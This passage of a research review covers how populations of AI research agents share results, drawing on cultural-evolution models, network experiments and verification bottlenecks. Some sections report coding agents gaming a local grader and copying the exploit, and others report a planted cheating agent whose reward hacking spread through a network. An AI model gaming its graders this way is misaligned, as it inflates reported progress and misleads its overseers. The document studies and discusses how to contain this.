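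Across 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked above 74% of public leaderboard entries on average, and the single agent ranked above 66%. Both had one GPU per task, so the team could not run its experiments in parallel, and any advantage had to come from choosing or carrying out experiments better. The team gained 18 points on drug-discovery tasks but nothing on protein engineering, where both were already near the top.

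The researchers separately measured the speed of parallel experiments on the autoresearch task. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, making experiments 1.52 and 2.18 times as fast. The team stayed the same, so these figures measure the benefit of extra GPUs, not of sharing or extra agents. They fit Amdahl's law if about 30% of the time goes to reasoning and other work that extra GPUs do not speed up. In that case, adding GPUs could make experiments at most slightly more than three times as fast, unless the agents could prepare new experiments while earlier ones were still running.

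### What happens when agents stop sharing

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of their system and ran the autoresearch task again. The table shows the best scores, where lower is better. Each score comes from a single run of about 50 experiments, except for two runs that went to 71. The run with fixed teams did not improve in the extra experiments, and the full system had reached its best score by about the 45th experiment.

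| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.9790 |
| Six independent agents | 0.9833 |
| Sharing, with teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 |
| Sharing, without analysts | 0.9817 |
| Shared records, without discussion | 0.9814 |
| Full system | 0.9777 |

Six independent agents did worse than one because they had to split 50 experiments, which left about eight each. Five of the six used one or two of theirs to make the same discovery, that a smaller batch helps. After that, the agents developed different programs and had no way to combine their improvements. The single agent could build each experiment on the best result so far.

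The full system avoided this loss. It beat the independent agents by 0.0056, and the standard deviation across its three repeated runs was 0.0010. But it beat the single agent by only 0.0013, and the average of the repeated runs, 0.9784, was even closer to the single agent's score. On this task, agents that shared results did much better than isolated agents of the same kind, but only about as well as one agent with the same number of experiments.

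Sharing does not account for all of the 0.0056. The independent agents had no analysts, so it is fairer to compare them with the agents that shared results but also had none. The sharing agents did better by 0.0016, which could easily be chance because each figure comes from one run. Agents that shared everything but had to stay in teams chosen in advance did no better than the independent agents. Their analysts recognised that some directions had failed, but this did not help because the rules did not let the agents move to others.

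How the teams formed also mattered. When the agents chose their own teams at the start and kept them, the score improved to 0.9806. When the researchers copied the starting teams and ideas from a successful run and kept the teams fixed, the score reached 0.9794. The full system, which could reorganise during the run, did better than both, though its lead over the copied teams is again small for single runs.

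The kernel experiments in *AReaL-RSI* also suggest that sharing needs some organisation. Agents with specialised roles had their largest lead over agents that shared without roles, rather than over independent agents, so in at least one case sharing without roles seems to have been worse than not sharing at all.

The effect of sharing also depends on the task. In a biology task about communication between cells, the full AutoScientists system scored 0.924, while independent agents scored 0.435. In a task to predict whether drugs might disturb the heart's rhythm, the full system averaged 0.853 over three runs, and the independent agents scored the same in their one run. In Meta's AIRA2, agents with a shared pool of solutions did much better than agents that always started from scratch. That lead also includes the benefit of memory, because the agents that started from scratch could not build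 on their own earlier solutions either.

Sharing lets several agents build one chain of improvements together, which is its best-supported benefit when the number of experiments is equal. On the autoresearch task, this brought them back to about the level of a single agent, and on the protein task the whole system clearly outperformed a single agent. Even matching a single agent over the same number of experiments is valuable, because several agents can prepare and run experiments at the same time and so finish sooner.

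At an equal number of tokens, the measured benefit is smaller. In Schmidgall and Moor's AgentRxiv, collaborating laboratories outperformed solitary ones by 1.3 percentage points at about the same cost, and Anthropic's agents found flaws at a similar rate per token with and without coordination. Neither AgentRxiv nor AutoScientists tested a single agent with as many tokens as the whole population, so they cannot show whether one agent would have made more progress by thinking for longer at the same cost.

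## Group size and the rate of innovation in models of cultural evolution

Most of the experiments on sharing used fewer than ten agents, too few to show what happens as a group grows to hundreds or thousands. Anthropologists have long asked a similar question about people. Cultural evolution is the way skills and tools change as people copy and improve on each other's work. According to an influential theory in this field, larger groups accumulate more skill, provided their members can learn from each other. The theory includes a simple equation for how fast a group improves.

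### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004) developed the equation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* to explain an apparent loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Bone tools appear in older Tasmanian sites but disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich argued that the island had too few people to preserve difficult skills.

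In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation, whose skill is h. Most learners end up below h, but a few exceed it through luck or experiment. Their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The curve peaks at h − α, so α is the gap between h and the most common skill level among the learners. A second parameter, β, measures how widely their skills vary. The long upper tail raises their average skill above the peak, to h − α + 0.577β.

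The next generation will copy the best of these N learners. The chance that one learner's skill is below some level x is

exp(−e^(−(x − h + α)/β)).

The chance that all N learners are below x is this expression raised to the power N, which multiplies the inner exponential by N. That has the same effect as moving the whole curve up by β ln N. The best learner's expected skill is therefore

h − α + β(0.577 + ln N),

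and the best skill changes in each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N). Average skill changes at the same rate, because each generation's average lies a fixed distance below the person it copied.

Copying loses skill, and having more learners to choose from regains it. The two effects balance when N = e^(α/β − 0.577), which is about 83 learners if α/β = 5 and about 1,670 if α/β = 8. A higher ratio means a harder skill. With a ratio of 5, about one learner in 150 does better than the person they copied, while with a ratio of 8 only one in 3,000 does. The table shows the change in skill per generation, in units of β:

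| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 5) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| 100 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | +4.8 | +1.8 |

If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the easier skill would still improve, but more slowly, while the harder skill would go from gaining 0.9β per generation to losing 0.5β. Henrich uses this difference to explain why Tasmanian stone tools seem to have improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

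Each doubling of N adds the same amount, β ln 2, or about 0.69β. Near the threshold, this can be a large relative increase. Going from 100 learners to 200 makes the easier skill grow almost five times as fast, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 makes it grow only 14% faster.

The threshold depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. Henrich got similar results with a logistic distribution, which has a similar tail. With a normal distribution of the same average and standard deviation, the group would need roughly 2,000 learners instead of 83 to maintain the easier skill. Larger groups still do better, but the exact numbers should not be taken literally.

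### Tools on islands

The best-known supporting evidence is a 2010 study by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, which compared the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups had at the time of Western contact. As the science writer Matt Ridley explains, they also scored each tool by its number of working parts, counting a stick for prying clams off a reef as one and a baited crab trap as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71.

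These counts measure how much technology a group has, while Henrich's equation gives the rate at which skill changes. One way to connect them is to assume that skills become harder to copy as they advance. Then α rises until growth stops, and a larger group stops at a higher level. If α rises in proportion to skill, each doubling of the group raises the final level by a fixed amount. Hawaii had 58 more kinds of tool than Malekula and a population about eight doublings larger, or about seven more kinds of tool for each doubling. But ten island groups are too few to distinguish this pattern from other curves.

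A larger comparison, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covered 40 groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. The risk of food shortages did not explain the relationship.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as environmental risk or how often people moved. Only two, one of them Kline and Boyd's, found that population size mattered. Even those two results might reflect specialisation, because larger societies have more full-time craftspeople, who get more practice. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* also concluded that fishing data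 from Oceania do not support Henrich's model.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. They also argued that the negative studies measured the wrong population. In the model, N is the number of people who learn from each other, which can be far larger than one village or language group if neighbours trade and visit. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory harder to test, since researchers rarely know how many people shared information. It also weakens positive findings based on simple population counts.

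The two sides also disagreed about whether people copy the most skilled member of their group. Vaesen and colleagues cited evidence that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and simulations in which larger groups had no advantage when learners copied the most common behaviour. But Henrich had already shown that if people copy the most skilled member only some of the time and their parents the rest, skill changes more slowly and the threshold stays the same. Field studies suggest that people do learn in both ways. Among the Aka of central Africa, children learn most skills from their parents, but boys and young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters.

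Tasmania is now weak evidence for the theory. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first, but bone points were simpler to make than the woven baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians made afterwards.

### Laboratory groups

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown population sizes because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known one in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male college students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 on virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and could see how well other members' tools performed. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools, less likely to let them get worse, and more likely to keep making both kinds.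 Small groups more often gave up the complicated net for the simpler arrowhead.

Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. Their reanalysis makes the experiment less decisive than its frequent citation suggests.

In experiments by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in 2014, each generation of participants learned image editing or knot tying from the one before. Participants who could learn from five people were better at keeping or improving their skills than those who could learn from only one. Those with five could see how well each had done, and most concentrated on the best.

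Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, removed this choice. They had 543 students make paper planes over eight generations. In three conditions, each student first had to inspect all the planes they were shown, which came from one, two or four people in the previous generation. In a fourth condition, students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

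| Condition | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Working alone | +1.38 m |
| Learning from one person | +1.21 m |
| Learning from two people | +0.22 m |
| Learning from four people | −0.23 m |

Students who saw four planes failed to improve, even though the best of four first-generation planes flew further than the best of one or two. Their own planes resembled the earlier ones less closely, which suggests that they had trouble remembering several designs at once.

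Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that this was not a test of Henrich's model, in which learners choose whom to copy. They are right, but the result still suggests that a larger group helps only if its members can find the best work without studying everything else. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size, including some of Derex's own, and two that do not.

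Hardly any of this evidence compares a group with one person who puts in the same total effort. In Derex and Boyd (2015), *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time, but the groups also used several times as many hours of labour.

### When groups combine ideas

Large groups gain so little in Henrich's model because each generation copies only one person. If 1,000 people each discover something useful, the group loses 999 of the discoveries. A group that kept them all would do much better. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* points out that a larger group invents more tools simply because it contains more inventors. Doubling the group would then double the rate of invention, as long as people did not keep inventing the same things.

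Growth can be faster still if new ideas come from combining old ones. K ideas can form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. If each person contributes a different idea, doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If a fixed share of pairs is useful and the group finds each useful pair as soon as it becomes possible, the number of new ideas per year grows with the square of the number already known, and progress accelerates without limit.

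This result depends on testing keeping up with the number of possible combinations. A hundred people with 100 ideas have about 50 pairs each to test, while 1,000 people with 1,000 ideas have about 500 each. If everyone can test only ten pairs a year, a group ten times as large finds ten times as many useful pairs, not a hundred times as many. The larger group could do better only if its members could predict which pairs were worth testing, since they would have more pairs to choose from.

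Combining ideas also requires them to differ. Derex and Mesoudi describe models in which contact between groups with different traditions speeds up innovation far more than Henrich's model would predict. But too much contact makes the groups alike, which leaves less to combine. They add that nobody knows how often real innovations come from combination, so these models show what is possible rather than how fast human technology has grown.

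### What changes when agents copy files

Henrich's model and its evidence concern people, so applying the model to AI agents is inference. One objection to it largely disappears if agents have a reliable leaderboard, because they can then copy the best. But the model has to be changed, because it uses a single random draw for both copying and experimenting, while an agent does them separately. The agent first copies a program exactly, so α is zero for that step, and then edits the copy.

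Most edits make a program worse, so there is still a gap α between the best program and the typical edited one. But the group also keeps the original file. If every edit fails, the agents have wasted some experiments but lost no skill, because they can start the next round from the same program. Even two agents can therefore preserve a technique of any difficulty. The threshold disappears, and group size affects only how fast the group improves.

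With this change, the effect of adding agents depends on how rare improvements are. When most rounds produce no improvement, the average gain per round is about βN·e^(−α/β), so doubling the number of agents nearly doubles the gain. Once N is well above e^(α/β), most rounds produce several improvements, but the group can use only the best one, so each doubling of N adds 0.69β to the average gain, as in Henrich's model.

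Karpathy's autoresearch run gives a rough idea of where this shift might occur. About one edit in 35 was an improvement (20 out of 700), which corresponds to α/β of about 3.5 if the results follow a Gumbel distribution. Returns would then start to diminish noticeably at around 35 agents. The table assumes that each agent makes one independent edit per round and that the success rate stays constant:

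| Agents | Improvements found per round | Progress per round if the group keeps only the best edit (one agent = 1) | Progress per round if all improvements add up (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 58 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 137 | 1,000 |

Ten agents rarely find two improvements in the same round, so the ability to combine improvements hardly matters. A thousand agents would find 29, and a group that kept only the best one would make about a seventh of the possible progress. Combining improvements therefore matters more as the group grows. But the last column is too optimistic, because some of the 29 would be duplicates and others would be incompatible.

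Duplicates are one sign that β may be small for copies of the same model. Henrich notes that when learners tend to make the same mistakes, α can be large while β is small. Halving β while keeping α the same would reduce the share of edits that are improvements from one in 35 to about one in 1,200. A group would then need far more agents to make the same progress.

Karpathy's success rate already reflects the habits of a single model, but his agent could see what it had tried before. Agents that start at the same time cannot see each other's unfinished work, so they may all try the same obvious change, as most of the independent agents did in the AutoScientists test. The effective β could therefore be smaller for a round of simultaneous edits than for a sequence of edits by one agent.

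Copying is also imperfect for knowledge that is not in the program. A file shows which settings an agent chose, but not why it chose them or what it had already ruled out. Another agent has to learn this from notes, which may be incomplete or wrong. Reading every agent's complete notes could also overload an agent, as four paper planes overloaded students, although language models can consider far more information at once than a student can.

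### Measuring α and β in agents

Researchers have already estimated α and β for people. Henrich and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Adrian Bell estimated them for women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel distribution.

A laboratory could do the same with agents. It might give 100 agents the same program, have each make one edit with the same budget, and test every edited program several times to average out random variation. The distance from the original score down to the most common new score would be α. The spread of the new scores would give β, since the standard deviation of a Gumbel distribution is 1.28β. The researchers should also count how many edits beat the original program, because the upper tail matters most and may not follow a Gumbel curve.

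Researchers could measure how much is lost in copying by giving some agents only a written description of the program and checking how far their reconstructions fall short of the original. They could also repeat the main test with a mixture of models to see whether variety increases β and how much it changes α.

The test also needs to start from programs at several stages of development, because improvements become rarer as research advances. Gao and colleagues started a single agent from an already improved program, and it found no improvement in 100 experiments, so its α/β was probably well above Karpathy's 3.5. If that is typical, progress in mature projects would stay almost proportional to group size up to larger group sizes, although each agent would contribute less. Researchers could then check the predictions by running groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents for several rounds and comparing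 their progress.

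## Who sees whose results: networks, copying and premature convergence

In Henrich's model, every learner can copy the best member of the group, and a shared leaderboard lets every agent do the same. An improvement then spreads as fast as possible, but all the agents end up working on the same program, even if another would have led further after more work. This is called premature convergence, because the population settles on one line of work before it has explored better ones. How soon it happens depends partly on the visibility network, which describes which agents can see which other agents' results.

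### What a slower network costs and gains

Suppose 32 agents compare results after every round and adopt a better program as soon as they see it. The table shows the largest number of agents that can have a new program after each round if agents can only see the results of agents that can also see theirs.

| Rounds since the discovery | Each sees all 31 others | Each sees six others | Each sees three others | Each sees two neighbours in a ring |
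|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 7 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 9 |

In the ring, the program needs 16 rounds to reach everyone. If it is the best starting point, the delay is a pure loss, because distant agents spend those rounds on inferior programs. But they may also improve their own programs, and one of theirs may be better by the time the new one arrives.

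Waiting to converge is worth more when early scores predict final scores poorly. Suppose a population is exploring eight directions whose final scores follow a normal distribution, and early scores have correlation r with final ones. If everyone moves to the early leader, the expected gain over the average direction is r·a_8 standard deviations, where a_8 = 1.42 is the expected maximum of eight standard normal draws. With r = 0.3, the gain is 0.43 standard deviations. If the population keeps exploring all eight directions until r reaches 0.8, the gain is 1.14. Waiting requires extra work on the seven directions that the population will then drop.

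### Simulated groups and human groups

A 2007 simulation by Lazer and Friedman made this trade-off well known. Its working-paper version, *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, models a group working on a complex problem, with less successful members copying more successful ones.

Such models represent a solution as a string of binary digits, which could stand for on-off choices in a training recipe. With 15 choices, there are 32,768 recipes. If the effect of each choice doesn't depend on the others, an agent that changes one choice at a time and keeps every improvement will always end at the best recipe. If the effect of each choice depends on several others, the landscape of scores is rugged, with many peaks (recipes that no single change can improve), most of them well below the highest.

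In each round of Lazer and Friedman's model, an agent copies the best solution it can see if that beats its own. Otherwise it changes one digit and keeps the change if it helps. When 100 agents can all see one another, they soon hold the same solution. They then have only 15 single changes left to try between them, and once none of these helps, the whole group is stuck. When each agent sees only its nearest neighbours, different parts of the network improve different solutions, and the best one still reaches everyone eventually. The well-connected network therefore improves faster at first, but the poorly connected one ends up with better solutions.

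An experiment with people gave the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for its most rewarding spot. It concluded that "efficient networks perform unambiguously better than inefficient networks" (quoted in *Copy or collaborate?*, a later paper on the dispute). Efficient networks are those that spread information quickly, and people in them also explored more.

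However, each player in these games saw the results of just three others, whichever network they were in. The networks differed in how many steps separated their most distant members. The experiment therefore never tested full visibility, and even its fastest networks would count as sparse in later tests on AI agents.

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) used a task in which discoveries build on one another. Students mixed three ingredients at a time into a remedy for a virtual virus and saw how well each mixture worked. Two of the 56 possible mixtures also unlocked a new ingredient, and each of these two started a separate path, A or B, with more ingredients to unlock. After unlocking the third new ingredient on either path, a player could get further only by combining the two paths.

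Each group had six players, and each player made 72 attempts. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after every attempt. In another 12, the players worked in three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts, after which individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Three pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient on path A | 50% | 92% |
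| The third ingredient on path B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups led at first, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. By then they had refined one path so far that anything new on the other path scored worse, so nobody had a reason to pursue it. All seven groups that found both third ingredients went on to combine them.

Isolation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had followed the same path, so the visitors brought nothing new. Chance alone would predict this. If three pairs each chose between two paths by tossing a coin, all three would choose the same path a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. Copies of one language model could choose the same path much more often. If each of three isolated teams had a 90% chance of choosing path A, they would all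 take the same path 73% of the time.

### Why the experiments disagree

The tasks differ in whether a group can leave a mediocre solution in one move. On Mason and Watts's map, players could try any spot from the start, so a player in a group stuck on a low peak could try somewhere distant and land on a higher one. In the remedy game, the good mixtures on path B required ingredients that a player could get only by working through the earlier steps on B, so a single bold attempt was almost useless. Derex and Boyd use this difference to explain why their result contradicts Mason and Watts's.

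Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer a different explanation, based on whom people copy. They simulated 100 agents for 200 rounds on a rugged landscape. Slow networks did better when agents copied the best solution among those they looked at, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common one. Copying the most common solution slows the spread of new solutions, which start out rare, and a fast network makes up for the delay. The same reversal appeared on Mason and Watts's map. Their players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours held, which resembles copying the most common one.

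The two explanations are compatible, and both suggest caution about letting every research agent see all the others' results. Research on a training program is usually cumulative, because a new optimizer may need days of work before it beats a well-tuned old one. Agents with a leaderboard also tend to copy the program with the highest score, not the most popular one.

The human experiment closest to machine-learning research fits this prediction. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models and adopted a solution only if it beat their own. Groups whose networks spread solutions slowly consistently found better models.

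Slow networks are not always best for this kind of work, though. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates agents that can copy each other or combine their different skills to find solutions none could reach alone. It finds that sparse networks do better when copying dominates, and dense networks do better when collaboration does. Language models can combine several programs, so wide visibility might suit them if they did this instead of copying the leader's program.

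How much interaction helps also depends on the stage of the work. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found that teams with more interaction were better at refining their work and teams with less were better at innovating, although both effects were modest. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents improved fastest by copying the best solution when the landscape had only one peak. Tuning a few settings of a finished design may be close to that case.

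### Early tests on artificial agents

SAPIENS, a 2022 study by Eleni Nisioti and colleagues, tested these ideas on artificial learners well before coding agents were good enough to do research. Its agents learned by trial and error from a stored record of their experience. They had to combine simple elements into new ones, and the researchers controlled which agents could share experience with each other. On tasks with misleading early rewards and many possible combinations, agents did best in a changing network, where they mostly learned in small groups but occasionally exchanged experience with others. When only one clear path led to the goal, sharing helped less.

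In 2024, Nisioti and colleagues tested the same idea with groups of language models playing Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items such as earth and water to make new ones. As in the remedy game, groups with changing connections did better than fully connected ones. Language models already know which everyday things plausibly go together, so they can guess at this game far more easily than at a research problem. Still, the result suggests that language models are prone to herding, as people are.

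### Thirty-two coding agents

*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, 2026) made a similar comparison with modern coding agents. In each run, 32 agents worked on a hard optimisation problem from ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems in which programs compete for the best score because nobody knows the perfect answer. Each agent wrote about a million tokens. Depending on the condition, agents could see the attempts and scores of all the others, or of only three or six. Bakker changed nothing else, and ran each condition three or four times.

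When all agents could see each other's programs, they copied the best one. On average, more than half of them were working on descendants of a single program in about half the time it took in a sparse network. That program was only slightly ahead of the others when the swarm converged on it, so small early differences may have decided the outcome. The swarm then stopped improving on the held-out test, a set of cases that agents could not use while developing their programs. Agents in sparse networks kept working on several families of programs for longer and continued to improve.

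Copying also spread a way of gaming the score. One agent began to exploit the local grader that the agents used to measure their progress, raising its score without making its program much better on other cases. With full visibility, nearly every agent quickly did the same, and more than 90% of the late gains disappeared on the held-out test. An agent can't tell from a leaderboard whether a program is a real breakthrough or just exploits the grader.

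This gaming spread in all four fully visible runs but in only one of 13 sparse runs. The numbers are small, but this is unlikely to be luck. If the network made no difference, the five affected runs would include all four fully visible ones only about one time in 480.

The agents still converged early when Bakker prevented them from overfitting to the grader, so gaming was not the cause. This supports the older explanation based on rugged landscapes. Better tests might stop a swarm from chasing false gains, but it could still commit too early to a program with a small, real lead.

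After the fully visible swarms had stalled, the sparse ones gained 5 to 16 times more on the held-out test. The ratio is large partly because it covers only the period after the fully visible swarms had nearly stopped improving. Suppose a fully visible swarm rises from 100 to 150 and then gains one more point, while a sparse swarm rises from 100 to 145 and then gains ten. The sparse swarm's late gain is ten times as large, but its total gain is 55 points against 51. A laboratory mainly needs to know how much better the final program is and how long the sparse swarm takes to overtake the fully visible one.

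The evidence on held-out scores is also weaker than the evidence on gaming. With four runs on each side, all the sparse runs would come out ahead by chance about once in 70 times, and with three on each side, once in 20. Most of the runs used one model on one contest problem. Bakker saw the same pattern with a different model on another optimisation problem, but in even fewer runs. Neither problem involved training a neural network, where experiments take longer and scores vary by chance. The runs also compared networks only with one another, so they do not show whether any of these swarms would do better than one agent given all 32 million tokens.

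Full visibility can still be much better than no sharing. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents communicate through a shared directory while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved one task that no single agent could. In this kind of test, one agent's breakthrough can be all the others need, so herding does little harm.

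Park and colleagues found similar benefits on problems closer to research. Four communicating agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents needed 3,160 and the best human solution 2,461. Independent agents sometimes did better, though, when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. Each agent in a team of four can see at most three others, the same number as in Bakker's sparsest networks, so these results cannot show whether 32 agents should all see each other.

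Bad practices can also spread through sparse links. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six others. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when an agent's neighbours mostly saw one another's work, though the experiment was too small to establish this difference.

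Differences between the tasks may explain why sparse networks limited gaming so much better in Bakker's study than in Vaid's. Vaid's programming problem had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, so agents could get a passing score only by cheating. But Bakker's agents could always try to improve their programs honestly. A sparse network may therefore protect a population from gaming only when agents can still make honest progress.

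### Facts known to only one agent

Agents can also converge too early when they discuss a decision instead of copying programs. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option. Suppose four agents must choose between two optimizers. All of them know of three tests that favour X, and each also knows of one test, unknown to the others, that favours Y. Each agent sees X ahead by three to one, but together they have four tests for Y and three for X. If nobody mentions the private results, or nobody gives them enough weight, the group chooses X.

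Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, who discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy and then voted. Each model was tested in 400 episodes. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave a majority of their votes to the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. One coin toss for the whole group would have been right 50% of the time, so groups running on most of the models did worse than chance.

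Anthropic compares this to studies of human groups, whose members never volunteer a private fact or do not press it once the others seem to agree. Automatically recording every agent's experiments in a common log would solve only part of the problem. Agents would not have to choose to mention a result, but the others could still give it too little weight. In a research population, an agent with a decisive result can also keep building on it until the others see the scores and are persuaded, but only if the population does not make every agent move to the current favourite.

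Mythos 5's lead suggests that better models may largely overcome the problem. However, hiring and property decisions differ from research, where agents can often settle a disagreement by running another experiment.

### Arranging who sees what

A laboratory with a few dozen agents could start by letting each one see the full programs and scores of three to six others. This is the best-tested design for coding agents, and it also cuts the tokens they spend on reading. Showing each agent a small random sample of the others' results could have a similar effect. Barkoczi and Galesic found that on rugged landscapes, agents that looked at three others did better in the long run than agents that looked at nine, even when every agent was connected to every other.

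Agents could share their best programs over sparse links and their failed experiments with everyone. A list of failures gives agents no leading program to copy, and it saves them from repeating one another's mistakes, so this arrangement might combine the advantages of both networks. This is an inference from how herding works, and none of these experiments tested it.

Another design divides the population into separate groups that exchange results at intervals, as islands do in evolutionary program search. The remedy game provides the clearest evidence for this design among people, and Nisioti's experiments suggest the same for artificial agents. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) found that intermediate levels of separation led to the most cultural accumulation. Because agents lose no skill in copying, they can probably tolerate longer separation than people. They may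 also choose to work in loosely connected groups. In *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026), a simulated society of language models formed lasting neighbourhoods with a few hubs and links between them.

Separating the groups achieves little unless they start in different directions, so a laboratory should assign the directions. The interval between exchanges also has to be long enough for each group to make progress. Derex and Boyd point out that separation matters only if groups make discoveries faster than those discoveries spread between them. Karpathy's agent found an improvement about every 2.4 hours, so groups of such agents that exchanged programs every hour would behave almost like a single group. With one exchange a day, each agent would have time to find about ten improvements. In a mature project, where improvements are rarer, the interval should be longer.

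A laboratory could also delay showing scores. Agents would see one another's ideas and code immediately, but would learn how well each program performed only after testing their own direction for a set time. This should make agents less likely to converge on an early leader, while still letting them borrow useful parts. The evidence is indirect, because pairs in the remedy game could see neither the mixtures nor the scores of other pairs. Delaying scores could also hold back discoveries that would help every agent, such as a faster way to run experiments, so a system might exempt such improvements.

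All these arrangements slow early progress somewhat. The partly connected groups in the remedy game trailed for the first half of the experiment, and the network that spread information more slowly in Lazer and Friedman's simulation came out ahead only in the long run. If a project has only a few hours, or only needs to tune a design that already works, letting every agent see all the results may well be better.

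## Checking, merging and building on results

Agents gain from the results they can see only if those results are right. A finding adds to progress once someone has checked it, made it compatible with the other findings, and used it in later research. More agents will almost always produce more findings, but whether they also speed up these later steps depends on who does them and how well.

### When findings arrive faster than anyone can check them

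Suppose each agent in a laboratory reports one improvement a day, and one in four of the reported improvements is real. Human staff check the reports by reading the code and repeating the experiments. They can check 20 a day, in the order the reports arrive.

| Agents | Reports per day | Checked per day | Confirmed per day | Waiting after 30 days | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
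| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 600 | 30 days |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 1,800 | 90 days |

Adding agents beyond the first 20 lengthens the queue of reports waiting to be checked, but the laboratory still confirms only five improvements a day. Agents could build on unchecked reports in the meantime, but work that relies on five of them would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sound. Even if nine in ten reports were real, the chance would be only 59%.

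A quick automatic test helps even if it is imperfect. With 40 agents, 10 of the daily reports are real and 30 are false. If the test removes 20 of the false ones, the staff can check the remaining 20 and confirm 10 improvements a day instead of 5. Beyond 40 agents, the queue grows again.

Another way to shorten the queue is to start fewer weak projects. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a design for populations of research agents in which independent reviewers compare competing proposals and divide a limited compute budget among them before any work begins.

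The agents could also do the checking. If a check takes an agent a third of a day, 80 agents can produce and check 60 reports a day and confirm 15 of them. Checking capacity then grows with the population, as long as the laboratory has enough GPUs to repeat the experiments. In its search for security flaws, Anthropic had the 45 coordinating agents review each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and valid. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes a preprint server called MoltJournal, whose rules balance publishing with reviewing by letting agents publish only after they have written adequate reviews of other agents' papers.

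Automated checking can be fast. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. The 135 papers took an average of 14 hours each to produce and 28 minutes to grade. But scientists in the field had helped write and correct the detailed list of conditions that the grading agent used for each problem, so the human effort had moved from judging the papers to defining what would count as success.

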